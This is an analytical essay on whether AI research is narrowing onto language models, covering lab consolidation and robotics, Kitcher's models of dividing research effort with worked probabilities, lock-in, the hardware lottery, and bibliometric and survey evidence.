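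| Google Brain and DeepMind merge, 2023 | Management, computers, later Gemini | Robot data, AlphaFold, Genie | One team would progress faster |
| Physical Intelligence, from 2024 | Google's pretrained models | Staff, robot data, tests | No existing store of robot movements |
| AMI Labs, from 2025 | The transformer | Data, objective, goal | Language models won't reach human-level intelligence |
| Ineffable Intelligence, from 2025 | Reinforcement learning | No pretraining on human data | Human data limits a system to what people know |
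| Robot tests of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | The trained model | Harness, sometimes a fast policy | To test a general model as a robot policy |
| OpenAI dissolves its robotics team, 2026 | Research team, perhaps later the model | Possibly robot data and hardware | General models can control robots |
| China's embodied AI | Base models, chips, software | Companies, robots, customers | A new industry, and several routes to AGI |

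Most of the groups that stayed apart said the reason was data. They thought the web lacked something they needed or, in Ineffable's case, that human data would limit a system. Groups that came together usually said that a model built for one purpose had become useful for another, or that they wanted to pool their computers. OpenAI has given both kinds of reason, six years apart.

These are the reasons people gave in public, and they often had others. Google merged its laboratories five months after ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI was losing a lot of money when it dissolved its robotics team.

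### What pulls groups together

Transfer is the best technical reason to consolidate. Once web pretraining had made RT-2 much better in unfamiliar situations, a robotics group that ignored language models was giving up that improvement. Using someone else's model is also faster than collecting new data and training a better policy, which no robotics group could do in a night. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that Jim Fan's robotics team at NVIDIA switched its software to GPT-6 Astra the day the model was released. Fan said this raised the team's scores on all its benchmarks to about 99% overnight. That figure can't cover everything the team has tested, because the same article gives its RoboLab results as 66% to 75%.

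The cost of computing power has a similar effect. Training a large model is very expensive, but copying and adapting one is cheap, so a company that has paid for a language model will want to use it as widely as it can. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) describe this as an economy of scale and add that a popular design attracts people who build tools and learn skills for it. Those tools and skills make the design more attractive to the next group.

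Benchmarks can also make research groups converge. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises work by Koch and Peterson, who noticed that several established methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. They partly blame tests that reward accuracy above all else. Deep learning models get more accurate as they get bigger, so they suit such tests better than methods with other strengths. If researchers can publish only by beating the record, improving the leading method slightly is safer than starting on a new one.

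Companies also copy one another, and investors encourage them to. A laboratory that copies the leader's approach and fails can at least say that everyone else made the same choice. Companies can also do well without being first, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell similar models. A company that continues to fund an unfashionable approach pays the whole cost, but rivals can copy the approach if it works. Klinger and colleagues review economic models in which this leads researchers to concentrate on the leading technology, even when everyone would benefit from having an alternative.

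### What keeps groups apart

Data is the most persistent difference between research groups. Web text can't easily replace the measured protein structures behind AlphaFold, or records of the forces a robot has to apply. These differences matter less when a general model needs only a few examples of a new task, as GR00T 2 often did, but someone still has to record those examples.

Robots also have to act quickly and without breaking things, and Astra has had trouble with both. A robot can't undo damage to its equipment the way a chatbot can rewrite a bad sentence. A company that fully accepts the language route could still want a small, fast policy and separate safety software on each robot.

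People who disagree with a laboratory's direction can leave and raise money for their own, as LeCun and Silver did. But departures don't always make research more varied. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after it had decided to close its robotics team, and their new company concentrated on language models from the start.

Governments can fund work that companies neglect. CSET argues that the United States should follow China's example by supporting several approaches to AI with national resources. Money alone probably won't be enough, since local governments in China have funded many companies that build on similar models. A government that wants variety has to fund different methods as well as different organisations.

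### How a field might divide its effort

It can be a mistake for every research group to take the same route, even if they all agree it is the most promising. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and each chemist has a better chance with the photographs. They all choose the photographs and never solve the problem, because only guesswork would have solved it.

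Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if some had chosen differently. Kitcher gives a real example from geology in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to rule out continental drift but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on it. Although their colleagues had good reasons to disagree, the stubbornness of these few benefited geology.

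Whether to divide depends on how quickly each route responds to effort. Kitcher's simplest formula for a route's chance of success is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where n is the number of people working on it, p is its chance of success with unlimited effort, and k sets how quickly extra people help. The first few people help most, and later ones add less and less.

We can apply this to an invented field with ten units of effort and two routes, A and B. A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − e^(−n/2)) and B with probability 0.4(1 − e^(−n/2)), where n is the effort each one receives. The routes are independent, so the failure of one says nothing about the other. With seven units on A and three on B,

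- A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − e^(−3.5)) ≈ 0.776
- B succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.311
- at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (0.224 × 0.689) ≈ 0.85

Putting everything on A gives only a 79% chance of success. The last three units raise A's chance by less than two percentage points, because A already has most of what it can use. Putting those units on B would give B a 31% chance of success, which helps if A fails.

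Now suppose that effort pays off slowly at first and faster later, as it might if a method works only at large scale. If the chances are 0.8(n/10)² and 0.4(n/10)², dividing the effort is a bad idea:

| Units on A | Units on B | Success if returns diminish | Success if returns accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
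| 0 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Two people could agree about how promising language models and robots are and still divide the money differently, because they expect different returns from scale. The evidence on returns is mixed. The scaling laws for text and robot data both show diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in scale lowers the error by a similar percentage. But a steady fall in error can produce a sudden rise in completed tasks, which may partly explain why Astra did so much better than GPT-5.5 on RoboDojo.

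Kitcher also considers a curve that combines the two patterns, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then levels off. In this case, the best choice depends on the size of the field. A field with more than twice the effort that either route can use can give both as much as they need. If one route could absorb all the field's effort, the field should put everything into the better route. So a field that was right to concentrate on one route when it had little money may be wrong to do so once it has hundreds of billions of dollars, unless its preferred route can use all of it.

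### Can ambition produce variety?

Nobody assigns all AI researchers to their routes, so they have to choose for themselves. Kitcher found that selfish scientists may spread themselves across routes better than high-minded ones. If each wants to win a prize for the discovery, and everyone on the successful route has an equal chance of it, a route becomes less attractive as it gets crowded because more people are competing for the same prize.

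With diminishing returns, the ten prize-seekers in the example would settle with seven on A and three on B, which is also the best whole-number split for the field. But this result depends on ignoring cases where both routes succeed, as Kitcher did to keep the algebra simple. If both can succeed and a coin toss decides which was first, only one person stays on B, because when B succeeds, A has often already won the prize. The field's chance of success is then 0.82, which is still higher than if everyone worked on A.

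In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Strevens (2003) studied the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argues that this custom allocates effort well when a second success would add little for society, even though it seems unfair to people who worked just as hard on something that failed or came second. That condition fits a mathematical proof fairly well, but it fits commercial AI less well, because a second good model gives customers a choice and lowers prices. A working household robot would also be valuable even if a language model had reached AGI years before.

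Muldoon and Weisberg, in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that these models unrealistically assume every scientist knows how likely each project is to succeed and what everyone else is working on. When they relaxed these assumptions in simulations, the simulated scientists sometimes divided their effort in the opposite way from what the original models predicted. This objection is especially strong for AI, because the largest laboratories keep many of their plans secret and experts disagree widely about each route's chances. Kitcher's model shows what the argument depends on, but we can't use it to calculate how many researchers should work on robotics.

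### What transfer does to the example

The case for dividing effort also depends on the routes being separate, which they often aren't. Suppose A is the language route and B the robot route, and each unit of effort put into A helps B half as much as a unit put directly into B. With diminishing returns, putting all ten units into A now also gives B a 37% chance of success, and the chance that at least one route succeeds is 87.0%. The seven-to-three split gives 86.2%, so a separate robotics programme no longer has an advantage.

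OpenAI's explanation for dissolving its robotics team follows this reasoning. But the reasoning assumes that transfer is large and that somebody will eventually connect the general model to a robot. If robot research also helped language models by the same amount, any split from six and four to ten and zero would give about 0.87, so the choice among them would hardly matter. Nobody has measured transfer from robots to language models well enough to know whether it is that large.

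Shared models can also make routes fail together. In the extreme case, B can succeed only if A does, perhaps because both need the same base model to understand the physical world. The seven-to-three split then gives 0.78, slightly worse than putting everything on A. A robot start-up that builds on a language model may well make a better robot, but it offers little protection if language models turn out to be a mistake. Generalist, which trains its models mostly from scratch, offers more, and AMI and Ineffable probably do too.

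### Lock-in

A field can also end up on the worse route and stay there. The economist Brian Arthur explained how in a 1989 paper on competing technologies. Suppose half of all users prefer technology A by three points and half prefer B by three points. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each user adds one point to the technology they choose, because it then has more tools and more people who understand it. At first everyone picks their favourite. But if A happens to get four users ahead, even people who prefer B will choose A, and B never gets another user. A wins because of the order in which people arrived, whether or not it is the better technology.

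Klinger and colleagues mention nuclear power as an example. Early military demand favoured reactors cooled by ordinary water, and the industry kept that design although it was less suitable for civilian use.

A field can find it hard to leave the worse of two routes. In the invented field, suppose returns accelerate as more researchers join a route, and all ten work on B, the worse one. Each has a 4% chance of the prize. Anyone who moved to A alone would have a 0.8% chance, so nobody moves. At least six would have to move together to improve their own chances, but with six on A, the field's overall chance of success falls from 40% to 33%. It rises above 40% only if a seventh joins them.

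Kitcher thought laboratory directors were a partial remedy, because they can take a whole group with them when they change their minds. LeCun and Silver can do something similar, since their reputations let them raise enough money to hire whole groups at once. But a director can also move a group the other way, as OpenAI's leaders did in November.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea may succeed by luck because it suits the computers and software of its time, while a better idea may look like a failure because nothing can run it efficiently. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades. Researchers had many of the main ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but these methods only became practical at scale in the 2010s, partly thanks to graphics chips developed for video games.

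Deep learning's success then attracted investment in chips designed for it. Hooker warns that specialised chips make it more expensive to try unusual approaches. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of text diffusion models, which start from noise and refine a whole passage instead of writing it one token at a time. They might be better in the long run, but chips and software optimised for ordinary transformers could leave them at a disadvantage.

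Hardware is a weaker explanation for the choice between language and robots. RT-2, π0, V-JEPA 2 and GPT-6 Astra are all built around transformers, so they benefit from much the same chips. Hardware would therefore be a poor explanation if LeCun's approach lost to language models. It would better explain a failure of China's brain-inspired research, because artificial neurons that send brief pulses are poorly suited to chips that multiply large tables of numbers.

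### Did a better method win?

OpenAI and DeepMind invested early in reinforcement learning for games and robots, but this doesn't seem to have locked them in. They turned to language models because those models improved predictably, did many tasks without separate training and attracted paying customers.

Some of the later evidence points the same way, including RT-2's gain from web pretraining and, with more reservations, Astra's results on RoboDojo. Companies also change base models without much difficulty, unlike users of QWERTY keyboards, the standard example of lock-in. Physical Intelligence went from PaliGemma to Gemma 3, and Fan's team adopted Astra in a day.

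Switching from one language-based model to another is easy because they are so similar. Moving to a system that learned without human data would be much harder, because the field has few tools for it and few people who know how to build one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that common tools and benchmarks have given momentum to models that predict one token at a time, which has narrowed the search for alternatives.

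The most direct test would be to give a rival method the same computing power and engineering effort as a leading language model. AMI has far too little money for that. OpenAI could afford it, but its researchers who weren't working on language models reportedly struggled to get computing power, so they might not have been able to demonstrate a better idea even if they had one.

Pretraining on human data probably won on its merits, and its success has probably made rival approaches harder to test. Together these are enough to explain why the laboratories agree, but it is unclear whether they would still agree after a fair comparison.

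### Is AI research getting narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure variety across the whole field. They took 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, picked out those about AI, and used software to sort their abstracts into topics. They measured diversity in three ways. For one, they multiplied together the shares of papers held by each pair of topics, multiplied the result by how different the two topics are, and added up the totals for all pairs. If two completely different topics each have half the papers, the score is 0.25, and it falls to 0.09 if one of them has 90%.

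"A Narrowing of AI Research?" concluded that diversity had stagnated in recent years, even as the number of papers grew enormously. Companies had the most money, but research involving them was less varied than academic research. It was also more influential, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The data ends a few months after GPT-3 appeared, so it covers the rise of deep learning but is too early to show how language models affected diversity.

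In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, including 440,000 in computer science. For each year they took thousands of random pairs of papers and measured how much the two papers' vocabulary differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In computer science the average difference fell at a nearly constant rate over the decade, while in physics and mathematics it barely changed. The fall began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

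Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to computer scientists gathering around deep learning and generative AI. The fall could happen without AI research itself becoming narrower. If AI grew from 30% to 60% of computer science papers, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 9% to 36%, which would lower the average difference between papers. The share of computer science papers with the same five sections in the same order also rose from 25% to 55%, which may account for a little of the shared vocabulary.

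*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers accepted by five leading AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of that year's papers.

The conferences also grew quickly, from 8,733 accepted papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, so the number of papers without that keyword nearly doubled, to about 16,000. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and video from noise, rose from about 128 to 2,101 over the same period, and work on reinforcement learning kept growing steadily. Some older topics declined. Papers on neural machine translation at the main language conference, for example, peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. Language models have therefore taken a much larger share of the field, but most of the rest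 of it has not shrunk.

Research communities are also merging. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracks where researchers in natural-language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, publish their work. They published about 4% of their papers at general machine-learning conferences in 2015 and 31% in 2025, while the share at their field's main conferences fell from about 80% to 63%. Language and vision researchers are now more likely to attend the same meetings and read each other's work. This should help good ideas spread, but it also exposes both groups to the same fashions.

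None of these studies measures money or computing power. A thousand academic papers on alternatives may cost less than training one large language model. Research could therefore look varied in a count of papers while nearly all the spending went to one path. Spending is a better measure of which routes get a serious trial, but companies seldom publish it in enough detail.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

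In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people (AAAI 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About 67% of those surveyed worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

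Fortune (2025) cited this survey result as support for LeCun's doubts about language models, and contrasted it with the optimism of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose predictions help to justify enormous spending on computers. But the question covered current approaches in general, so someone who thought language models needed one more good idea could give the same answer as someone who thought they were useless. Most respondents were also academics, who may be less impressed by scale because few of them can afford it. Staff at the large laboratories have the opposite bias because their jobs depend on scaling.

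Of the 31% of survey respondents who chose to answer questions about embodiment, 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. As the report acknowledges, people interested in robots were presumably more likely to answer. The report's chapter on embodiment is less firm, saying that acting in the world lets a system learn about causes but that a body is not strictly necessary for this.

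Developers have changed their approaches since the survey, which makes the respondents' prediction hard to score. The models that proved famous theorems in 2026 relied on much more reinforcement learning and tool use than most models available at the time of the survey. If one of them counts as AGI, the respondents could still say that scaling alone didn't produce it.

There is no comparable survey from after Astra's release, but an investor who attended IROS, a large robotics conference, in September 2026 gave Huxiu's writer an informal impression of opinion there. About a third of attendees thought language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general models and specialised robot models to do different jobs, and the rest thought general models would never really master the physical world.
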